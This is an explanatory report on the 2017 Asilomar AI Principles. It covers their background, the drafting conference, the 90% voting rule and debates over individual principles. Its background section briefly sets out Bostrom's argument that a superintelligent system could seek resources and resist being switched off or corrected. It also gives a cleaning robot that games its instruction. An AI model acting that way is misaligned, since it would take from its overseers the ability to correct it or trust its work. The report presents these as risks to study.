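# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles: one list for AI ethics and catastrophic risk

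## AI ethics and catastrophic risk before 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Participants in a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, agreed on them in January 2017. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then published the list as an open letter for others to sign. FLI is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), it was founded in 2014, and its founders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark.

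Some of the principles concern privacy, the explanation of automated decisions and the sharing of AI's benefits. Others concern AI systems that improve themselves and machines far more intelligent than people. Before 2017, mostly different people in different institutions worried about these two groups of issues, though some people worried about both.

### The terms

Near-term issues are harms from AI systems already in use or close to it, such as loss of privacy, decisions nobody can explain and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of whole societies or larger. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

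The AI products of 2016 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, such as translating text or labelling pictures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a cycle in which a system rewrites its own program code, the new version can make improvements that the old one could not, and so on until the system surpasses human intelligence. Some writers call a fast version of this an "intelligence explosion". Nobody in 2016 had seen one, and people disagreed about whether it was possible.

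Value alignment means designing AI so that its goals and behaviour accord with human values. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from a standard textbook. Told to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot learns to empty its dust container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. It follows the instruction exactly, but the owner wanted a clean floor.

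### Superintelligence, Puerto Rico and the grants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for worrying about the same mistake in a much more powerful machine. In outline, he argued that high intelligence does not bring good goals with it, since a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. Most aims give a system reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. If machines pass the human level quickly, people may get only one chance to set the goals correctly, because a superintelligent system could resist later correction. Such a system could therefore be dangerous without malice. Bartosch and colleagues illustrate this by extending an example of Stephen Hawking's. In their version, careful engineers build a dam, resettle the people, and move the mammals and birds, but drown the ant colonies that nobody had thought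 about.

The case for special early work depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If they improve gradually, people can find and fix bad goals as they do other engineering faults, which weakens the case but doesn't eliminate it.

FLI took these questions to AI researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It kept the press out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission. The organising committee included three founders of DeepMind, which Google owned, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four main sessions of three hours each, on jobs and the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. The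 Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, also sent Michael Osborne, who presented research on automation and employment. So the 2015 meeting already gave near-term issues about half the time.

An open letter followed within days. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words superintelligence or extinction, and this mildness probably helps to explain why such a wide range of people signed. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, signed. So did Bostrom, Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence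 Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the control of superintelligent systems. By early 2016 the letter had more than 8,000 signatures.

The detail sat in the attached research paper, the one by Russell and colleagues. They sorted its contents by time. Under short-term priorities they listed forecasts of which jobs machines will take, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and four technical problems:

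- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or checking that a system which meets them does not still behave badly;
- security against tampering;
- control by people once the system is running.

Under long-term priorities, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" returns to the same technical headings for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification, for instance, becomes harder when a system rewrites itself. Ideally, the system would prove that its successor is sound, but a result of the logician Kurt Gödel prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from establishing, in the obvious way, the accuracy of another one much like itself.

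Some researchers justified work on long-term AI problems as a form of insurance. Experts disagreed widely about the chance of human-level AI, but few would say with great confidence that it was negligible. Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. People insure their homes against fire without expecting one, and by the same reasoning a small probability of human-level AI justifies a modest research budget. But this argument doesn't show how to rank the long-term problems against harms that have already arrived.

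On 15 January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reported that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the teams were to share about $7 million, some of it from a second funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, and that FLI held back $4 million of Musk's programme for later. Open Philanthropy put its own part at $1,186,000. People often describe the grants incorrectly as $10 million for 37 projects, as Bartosch and colleagues do.

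Fortune (2015) presented the programme as a response to the fear of disaster that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates shared, but the projects were more varied. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received funding to study how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human interests, and three teams worked on machines that learn people's preferences by watching them. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on AI that explains its decisions, Michael Webb at Stanford on economic effects, and Heather Roff on human control of weapons. Roff had spoken in the law and ethics session in Puerto Rico. Tegmark, by then FLI's president, complained that the Terminator films distracted people from the real issues.

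### AI ethics in 2016

People working on AI ethics started with systems that courts, employers and police forces were already buying. Privacy was their oldest concern. The White House had published two reports on it in 2014 under the heading "big data", before AI became the usual term. Russell and colleagues asked how the right to privacy should apply once software can interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails.

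Opaque and biased decisions drew the most attention in 2016, largely because of an investigation that the news organisation ProPublica published in May. It examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scored criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Some American judges consulted these scores. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests in a Florida county and found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge and said that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true, because when recorded reoffending differs between two groups, no imperfect score can mean the same thing in both and also make each kind of error equally often in both. The defendants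 had no part in choosing which kind of fairness to put first, though someone had to make that choice.

A program can be biased even if its programmers are not. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, gives an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a program to spot false names, and the program learns that a first name which occurs only once is probably invented. This rule works well overall but fails for a small ethnic minority with its own first names, which are rare in the data because the group is small. Such faults are hard to find because trained models are opaque. Engineers can read every number in a model, but there may be hundreds of millions of them, and reading them does not reveal a reason that a rejected applicant could contest.

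The Council's report cited an analysis by the president's economic advisers, who expected automation to hit lower-wage jobs hardest and perhaps widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. In December, the Executive Office of the President published a separate report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

FLI was one of the main campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. At a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, Stuart Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh presented an open letter that FLI had helped to organise. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but said that this also makes it easier to go to war. They feared that such weapons would become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov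 rifle. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) ends with a call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed at the launch, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), an advocacy group that already wanted a ban, welcomed the letter. The US government did not take up the idea. It held that every weapon must comply with the laws of war, and the Council's report pointed out that diplomats had never defined "meaningful human control".

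Several other groups were working on these subjects by the end of 2016. In July, AI Now held a meeting in New York on AI's near-term social and economic effects. Upturn, a technology and civil rights research group, questioned whether crime-prediction software was fair or even effective. In September, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, and Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI. In December, the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, released a first draft of ethical guidance that, unusually, included a chapter on AGI.

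### The White House report of October 2016

The Council's report was one of the few official documents of the period to discuss both AI ethics and catastrophic risk, and it did so at some length. The Council's staff had held five public workshops and read 161 written submissions. According to the Future of Life Institute, many workshop speakers wanted the government to prioritize short-term concerns over AGI.

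The Council agreed, writing that "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI should have little impact on current ...". It gave two reasons. First, it accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also cited a survey in which half the researchers who answered put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more, though it called those predictions highly uncertain. Second, it argued that a government that took the fears seriously should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies as one that did not, because the best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems.

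This second reason is only partly convincing. Testing, secure software and trained safety engineers would help with both present harms and long-term risks. But no court or car maker in 2016 needed a proof that a self-rewriting program will stay safe, so work on present harms would not produce one. The Council still favoured investment in research on longer-term capabilities, said that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, and recommended that officials watch for milestones on the way to general AI. This position is close to the insurance argument of Russell and colleagues. The disagreement was about priority, since the Council held that fear of superintelligence should not be the main driver of policy.

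President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired* that month. The World Economic Forum (2016) highlighted his remark that most people worry about losing their job to a machine, not about the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) highlighted his remark that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks for general intelligence on the horizon. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had been in Puerto Rico, thought the Council's report was too timid. The Council had mentioned that many people compare AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

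### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists already knew Asilomar, where FLI held its 2017 conference, for a 1975 meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genetic material from one organism into another, a technique they called recombinant DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed to insert genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium of the human gut, and other scientists worried about what might escape. Berg chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that in 1974 published a letter asking researchers to stop such experiments until they understood the hazards better. Researchers did stop, in what Blue and Hogan call the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar for four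 days to work out how to resume. They recommended containing the new organisms with physical barriers in the laboratory and biological barriers to keep them from spreading. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

Ever since, "Asilomar" has been shorthand for scientists who notice a danger in their own work and write the rules before a legislature does. Berg attributed the success to a narrow agenda of plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Critics find the model undemocratic for much the same reason. Bringing AI researchers to the same conference grounds to write principles invited the comparison, although CSER (2017) noted that the meeting's more direct predecessor was the one in Puerto Rico. The comparison is loose in places, because the biologists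 of 1975 had already stopped their experiments and a public agency could attach their rules to its grants. AI researchers had no moratorium in place, and the Council expected private companies to drive most of the progress in their field.

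## How the January 2017 conference produced the 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began drafting the list before the conference. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and ways to simplify the list, and condensed it into a set of draft principles.

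The organisers do not name the reports in their account, but Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, gives some idea of which ones mattered. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he mentioned the principles from Stanford, the IEEE and the White House, and said he signed FLI's list because it was something like a "meta-analysis" of such proposals. That description is generous, because a medical meta-analysis pools measured results by a stated rule, whereas FLI's organisers pooled opinions and judged for themselves which ones overlapped. Still, the compiling probably helps explain how both agendas got onto the list. The White House report and the IEEE draft each covered both, so anyone working from them had material on both.

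Before the meeting, the organisers surveyed the attendees, asking how to improve the list and which principles were missing. They used the answers to revise the list, significantly by their own account, and took the new version to Asilomar.

### The programme and the people in the room

FLI ran two events back to back from 3 to 8 January 2017 (Conn 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). The first was a two-day workshop where holders of FLI's research grants presented work on verification, on control and on how machines could learn human values. One panel debated whether recursive self-improvement would bring a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". The conference opened with a reception on the evening of Thursday 5 January and ended at lunchtime on Sunday.

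The conference had five main sessions of three hours each, two of them on human-level AI or something beyond it. On Friday morning the speakers reviewed progress in AI, economics and law since the Puerto Rico meeting, and in the afternoon they discussed how automation could raise prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose. The Saturday morning session covered human-level AI, including whether and when it would arrive. The Saturday afternoon session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" and included a panel with Musk, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The Sunday morning session covered law, policy and ethics.

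The conference was by invitation only. The guests included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind; Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI; Yann LeCun of Facebook; and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founders of AI Now. A UN chemical weapons inspector and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also attended. Jeffrey Sachs, the Columbia economist, spoke on the economy, and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union joined the policy panel.

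Sources give widely different attendance figures. The organisers gave a round figure of more than 100. The technology site Gizmodo wrote of "dozens of experts", as did Grebey in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* put the number of researchers in the "hundreds", and some later papers give a figure of about 1,000. The best evidence is the group photograph that Conn published. Its caption covers 83 people standing and 58 sitting, one of them marked only with a question mark, and Conn adds 16 people who missed the photograph, for a total of 157. Hassabis and Rao Kambhampati were both on the programme but appear in neither list, so the true figure was probably about 160, including FLI's own staff.

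The figure of 1,000 attendees is about six times too high. It most likely comes from confusing attendees with signatories. Grebey counted 892 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories soon after publication, and FLI later reported 1,200.

### The mood, and the lunch tables

FLI asked participants not to report who had said what, and published recordings only with the speaker's approval. Most of what outsiders know about the mood therefore comes from attendees' general impressions. The blogger Scott Alexander published his a month after the meeting, in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex.

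He described the conference as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One popular talk was about breaking the taboo on the subject. The speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his work on AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

Alexander thought it was clever of the organisers to offer people a few days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and then "sandwich an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle". AI researchers who doubted that superintelligence was a serious subject could tell their friends they had come for the rest. The timetable partly supports him, because the superintelligence session did fall between Friday's economics and Sunday's law and ethics. But the organisers gave the subject more than one afternoon, since human-level AI had already taken up Saturday morning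 and much of the workshop earlier in the week had been about the safety of advanced systems.

Alexander's account is in tension with FLI's. The organisers wrote that they wanted to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist", but Alexander thought the conference itself was changing that vision. Researchers heard prestigious colleagues call for work on AI safety, heard the applause, and learned that others had won lucrative grants for it. In his view, this created common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

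Both descriptions could be accurate. Many of the researchers may have held such views privately for years, as the postdoc and his professor had, and the meeting would then have revealed existing agreement. Others may have agreed because the people around them did. The organisers surveyed attendees before the conference and again at the end of the drafting. Comparing the two surveys would help to separate these explanations, but the organisers' account does not include a comparison.

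Participants discussed the principles in breakout sessions, which were scheduled for two hours on Friday and two on Saturday. Alexander also remembers discussing them over lunch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the groups looked for basic principles "we could all agree on". They improved some of the principles the organisers had brought, added several new ones, and in some cases produced two or more competing versions of the same principle.

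Alexander thought most of the material was "generic platitudes" and compared the discussion to the hallucinations people have in a sensory deprivation tank, when their senses have too little to work on. His own table went well, though. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated it, explained the moral ideas behind each suggestion, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the whole project and others became deeply invested in it. His girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". These accounts are second-hand, but Gizmodo also described the discussions as often contentious.

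The unevenness matters because these groups wrote some of the wordings that everyone later judged. Whether a lunch group sharpened a principle, wrote a rival version or left it unchanged depended partly on who sat together and how good their moderator was. The final survey corrected for some of this by putting every version to all the attendees, but it could not include better wordings that a badly run group had never written.

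### The final survey and the 90% rule

At the end, the organisers asked all attendees how far they supported each version of each principle, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. Signing the list was a separate, voluntary step.

The organisers apparently chose the 90% threshold late. FLI has since rewritten its account of the process, but Malte Rehbein, a professor of digital humanities at the University of Passau, quotes the earlier text in his 2018 critique, *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*. In it, the organisers wrote, "This consensus allowed us to set a high bar", which suggests that they saw strong agreement in the results before deciding how much agreement to require. If so, the lunch groups were not deliberately writing for a 90% vote, and the organisers used the threshold afterwards to select from existing wordings.

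To show how the threshold sorts sentences, this example has 100 voters and requires 90 votes for a sentence to pass. The numbers below are invented, and they favor the people who take superintelligence seriously.

| Sentence | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is likely this century. | 89 | 11 | Fails |
| Superintelligence is unlikely this century. | 11 | 89 | Fails |
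| We should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities. | 97 | 3 | Passes |

Eleven objectors are enough to block the first sentence, although 89 people believe it. The second sentence fails as well. Almost everyone can accept the third, which comes from principle 19, Capability Caution. The 89 believers do not want anyone to assume a low ceiling on AI. Most of the 11 doubters can vote for it too, because a person may think superintelligence improbable without claiming to know where the limit lies. Only someone who is confident of a limit, or who dislikes what the sentence implies, has a reason to vote no. The principle itself opens with the words "There being no consensus", so it takes the disagreement as its premise.

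Two researchers who signed the principles supported Capability Caution for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he thought this distracted from larger near-term problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it because he wanted people to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become maximally capable. Taken literally, his advice is itself a strong assumption about upper limits, though a cautious one.

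A high approval threshold tends to favour conditional rules over forecasts. A forecast gives everyone with a different forecast a reason to object, but a person who expects superintelligence never to arrive can still vote for a rule about how people should develop it. Undefined words also help, because voters who would object to a particular definition can supply their own meaning. Lin told Gizmodo that there was a lot of talk at Asilomar about aligning AI with human values, "but little discussion of what these human values are".

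The 90% rule applied to each principle separately, so it does not guarantee that 90% of the participants supported the whole list. With 100 voters, each of the 23 principles could have had up to ten opponents. If the opponents were different people each time, ten principles would be enough for everyone to have objected to one. Objections probably clustered, with the same few sceptics voting against several of the long-term items, in which case most participants would have accepted the whole list. The organisers' account doesn't show whether this happened or how many attendees answered the survey. If all 157 people on Conn's lists had voted, it would have taken 16 of them to block a principle.

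### Ninety per cent to forbid, or ninety per cent to permit

Rehbein objects that under the Asilomar rule, a proposal to forbid a technology needs 90% support, and the technology stays permitted if the vote falls short. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which serious possible harm justifies preventive action before anyone has proven the harm. A precautionary rule would require 90% agreement to permit the technology.

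Rehbein's example is autonomous weapons. The list does not ban them, and principle 18 says only that people should avoid an arms race in them. He thinks people should ask whether 90% are in favour of autonomous weapons, in which case one could allow them, rather than whether a 10% minority can be found to prevent a ban.

Suppose that 70 people out of 100 want to ban these weapons and 30 want to allow them. The Asilomar rule gives no ban, because fewer than 90 people want one. The precautionary version gives a ban, because fewer than 90 want to allow the weapons. The two rules give opposite results whenever between 11 and 89 people want a ban, so the starting assumption decides almost any divided question.

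Rehbein also complains that the high bar excludes critical voices and minorities. This needs some qualification, since a high threshold usually protects minorities, and here any group of more than 10% had a veto. But critics who wanted a stricter list could use the veto only to strike out sentences they thought too weak, which would have left the list weaker still. They could not add anything without the consent of nearly everyone else.

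His inference that the signatories apparently have nothing against autonomous weapons is weaker. FLI itself had helped organise the 2015 letter that called for a ban. In August 2017 Musk, who had endorsed the principles, joined Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and other founders of about 100 companies in asking the United Nations for a ban, as Kumar (2017) reported in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*. The absence of a ban from the list is therefore poor evidence of what the participants thought. If anything, it helps his case against the rule, because a meeting with several prominent supporters of a ban still published a list without one. It is unclear whether anyone put a ban to the vote at Asilomar.

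Rehbein's alternative has problems too. If 90% must agree before anyone may use a technology, 11 people in 100 can block a medical program as easily as a weapon. Somebody would first have to decide which technologies are dangerous enough for the strict rule, and people would disagree about that as well. The Asilomar participants also had no power to permit or forbid anything, so leaving out a ban did not change the law on autonomous weapons. The omission does harm mainly if governments or companies later treat the list as a complete set of limits. Rehbein wanted everyone affected to take part in the decision, not only the people at one conference. He thought the gap between technology and legislation ought to lead to a moratorium, but he could hardly imagine one, given the economic and political interests involved.

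The principles' lack of power is also an argument for a high threshold. Nobody had to obey them, so their influence depended on how many people in the field would support them. Lin argued in Gizmodo that norms can shape behaviour without legal force. He noted that the United States had not signed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines but still abided by it, because breaking such a strong norm would do the country too much harm. A norm that 55% of a room supports is not strong in this sense, because the other 45% can ignore it with a clear conscience.

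The 90% threshold also made it harder for the organisers to impose their views on the participants. FLI existed partly because of worries about catastrophic risk, its sponsors for the meeting included Musk and Tallinn, and it had chosen the guests and written the first draft. With a simple majority, it could perhaps have obtained a much more alarming list, and sceptics would have had good reason to call the exercise rigged. Under the 90% rule, the long-term items needed votes from people who doubted that superintelligence was near. The inclusion of those items is therefore better evidence of broad acceptance than a stronger text with 60% support would have been.

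Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the local organisers, defended the vague wording. Of the first principle, which calls for "beneficial intelligence", he told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He thought a loose text could, at an early stage, get developers to think about the consequences of their tools at all. FLI's original post also defended the loose wording, in a passage highlighted by the French site Next INpact. The organisers admitted that the list was open to differing interpretations, but said that current default behaviour on many issues could violate principles most participants thought important.

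This defence works best if the list is a first step. Later drafters can make an agreed but vague text precise, and the threshold can then be worth its drawbacks. If nobody does that work, the text stays vague. Gizmodo noted that the principles came with no provision for enforcing or updating them.

### The date of publication

The Asilomar principles were public by 31 January 2017, when CSER reported that more than 1,500 people had already signed them. On 1 February Bill Hibbard published a reply to the "recently published" list, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), and by 3 February Next INpact counted more than 2,300 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the web page that hosts the text and collects signatures, is dated 11 August 2017. Some reference works, including the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's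 *Asilomar AI Principles*, have copied that date, but it cannot be right for the principles themselves.

FLI therefore published the principles in January 2017, though the exact day is less certain. The web address Rehbein gives for FLI's post about the drafting contains the date 17 January, and the current version of that post is dated 18 January, so the list was probably public within about ten days of the conference. The August date may record a later change to the page.

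## What the principles say and how the text joins the two agendas

The Asilomar AI Principles open with a two-sentence preamble that praises the AI tools people already use every day and looks forward to what AI could do "in the decades and centuries ahead". The 23 principles follow under three headings and total about 500 words. Research Issues (principles 1 to 5) covers how people should fund and conduct AI research. Ethics and Values (6 to 18), the longest group, contains most of the near-term issues, and Longer-term Issues (19 to 23) contains the long-term ones.

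### The list

The table paraphrases the text on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website. The labels in the last column are this report's judgement of the wording, not FLI's. "Present" means systems that people were using in 2017 or were close to using, "future" means far more capable systems, and "both" means that the principle can reasonably apply to either.

| No. | Name | Group | Content | Systems |
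|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research Goal | Research | Create beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence | Both |
| 2 | Research Funding | Research | Fund work on beneficial use, with four sample questions | Both |
| 3 | Science-Policy Link | Research | Healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers | Both |
| 4 | Research Culture | Research | Cooperation, trust and transparency among developers | Both |
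| 5 | Race Avoidance | Research | Teams cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety | Both |
| 6 | Safety | Ethics | Safe and secure for a system's whole working life | Both |
| 7 | Failure Transparency | Ethics | People can find out why a system caused harm | Both |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | Ethics | Auditable explanations when courts use autonomous systems | Present |
| 9 | Responsibility | Ethics | Designers share moral responsibility for use and misuse | Both |
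| 10 | Value Alignment | Ethics | Highly autonomous systems keep to human values | Both |
| 11 | Human Values | Ethics | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | Both |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | Ethics | People control the data they generate | Present |
| 13 | Liberty and Privacy | Ethics | No unreasonable loss of liberty through use of personal data | Present |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | Ethics | AI helps as many people as possible | Both |
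| 15 | Shared Prosperity | Ethics | AI's economic gains go to all of humanity | Both |
| 16 | Human Control | Ethics | People decide whether and how to delegate decisions | Both |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Ethics | Power from highly advanced AI supports civic life | Future |
| 18 | AI Arms Race | Ethics | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Present |
| 19 | Capability Caution | Longer-term | No strong assumptions about AI's upper limits | Future |
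| 20 | Importance | Longer-term | Plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match | Future |
| 21 | Risks | Longer-term | Effort against risks in line with their expected impact | Both |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Longer-term | Strict controls on self-improving or self-replicating AI | Future |
| 23 | Common Good | Longer-term | Superintelligence only for shared ideals and all humanity | Future |

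On this reading, 14 principles apply to both present and future systems, five only to future ones, and four only to present ones. Other readers would classify a few differently. Someone who considered the social networks of 2017 "highly advanced" could already apply principle 17 to them, and the two privacy principles will still matter when systems are more capable.

The three headings don't separate the two agendas cleanly. Researchers on superintelligence had made value alignment prominent, and it is one of the central ideas of research on catastrophic risk. Yet it is number 10 on the list, between Responsibility and Human Values, so readers who skipped the last five principles as science fiction would still have come across it. Principle 21 is in the last group but covers every risk from AI.

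### Wording that fits any level of capability

Most of the 14 shared principles work for both agendas because the drafters did not specify how capable the system is. The clearest example is the Safety principle, that AI systems should be safe "throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". An engineer can apply this to a self-driving car, and a MIRI researcher can apply it to a machine that rewrites itself. Nobody in 2017 knew how to verify a self-rewriting program, but both can sign because verification is expected only where "feasible". That qualifier also excuses developers from proving a system is safe in the case where failure might be worst.

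Much of what outsiders know about how signatories read individual principles comes from a series of interviews and articles by Ariel Conn of FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, the index to the series, lists 15 interviews and 13 articles on individual principles, so ten principles never got an article. Judging by the titles, these include Judicial Transparency and Recursive Self-Improvement. Most of Conn's interviewees had signed the principles, which makes their complaints more interesting.

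Lin asked who could object to the safety principle, but told Conn that it might miss half the problem. He recalled someone saying on stage at Asilomar that even if God handed people a perfect AI, they could still misuse it. Lin thought safety also required policy and social norms.

Signatories suggested more changes to the Value Alignment principle, which says designers should build "highly autonomous" systems so that people can be assured their goals match human values. Conn (2017) asked several of them about it in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* Toby Walsh wanted to remove the word "highly", because less autonomous systems should be aligned too and work on simple systems would help with harder ones later. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, wanted to include systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" was too strong,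 since some human values are innate and machines may never learn them completely. He suggested something like "we'll do our best". Walsh's and Rossi's changes would have made the principle more useful for the products of 2017, while Bengio's would have made it easier to satisfy at every level of autonomy.

None of these edits settles whose values count. Stefano Ermon of Stanford pointed out that people in different cultures and economic circumstances disagree about values, and Roman Yampolskiy added that even shared values change over time. Anca Dragan, who works on robots at Berkeley, described an approach that avoids fixing the values in advance. The designer gives the machine an uncertain idea of its objective, and the machine treats what people do and say as evidence about it. The cleaning robot from the textbook example would start out unsure whether its owner cares about the amount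 of dirt collected or about a clean floor. When the owner stops it from tipping dust onto the floor, the robot gives more weight to the second possibility. This helps with one owner but does not tell a designer what to do when two owners disagree.

Principle 16, Human Control, is easy to apply to present products. Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017) opens with Google Maps, which most people allow to choose their route, and then a car that might one day choose the destination too. The principle becomes harder to apply as the stakes rise. A court that buys risk scores for defendants has chosen to delegate part of a decision, so humans are in control in the sense of principle 16, although the defendant had no say. People may be unable to take back a decision they have delegated to a superintelligent system, and the principle covers only the choice to delegate.

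Lin also thought the amount of human control should depend on the kind of decision. A driver who swerves into another car by reflex has made a blameless mistake, but a self-driving car makes the same swerve because of its programming or training, so the harm starts to look premeditated.

The list uses almost the same language about benefit in both halves. AI should help "as many people as possible" in principle 14, the prosperity it creates should benefit "all of humanity" in 15, and superintelligence should be for the benefit of "all humanity" in 23. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explained why it helps to agree on this early. Some person, company or nation will get a powerful technology first, and the principle is a way of telling them in advance, "It's not yours." That argument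 applies to both a profitable medical program and superintelligence, though the stakes are far higher for superintelligence. John Havens, who ran the IEEE's ethics initiative, worried that people would read the principle as promising only the benefits they could afford, and wanted to add "issues of wealth, GDP, notwithstanding".

Lin objected that principles 1 and 14 implicitly assume consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Suppose a program helps a million people a little and badly harms a thousand. Someone who counts beneficiaries will approve, but someone who starts from rights may not. The second person can appeal to principle 11, which covers dignity and rights. But the drafters did not rank the principles, so the list doesn't settle a conflict between 11 and 14.

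### Conditions in the long-term items

Principles 19 to 23 are about very capable systems, so the drafters could not leave out the level of capability. They used conditions and hedges instead.

The stated reason for Principle 19, Capability Caution, is a lack of consensus, so it would no longer hold if researchers one day agreed on AI's limits. Dan Weld supported the principle because he opposed unjustified assumptions, and Yampolskiy because he wanted worst-case planning. Weld also feared a distraction from nearer problems, which Conn (2017) describes in more detail in *How Smart Can AI Get?* Weld thought job loss might call for guaranteed health care, education and income. He was also more afraid of a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than of a system deciding to do it by itself.

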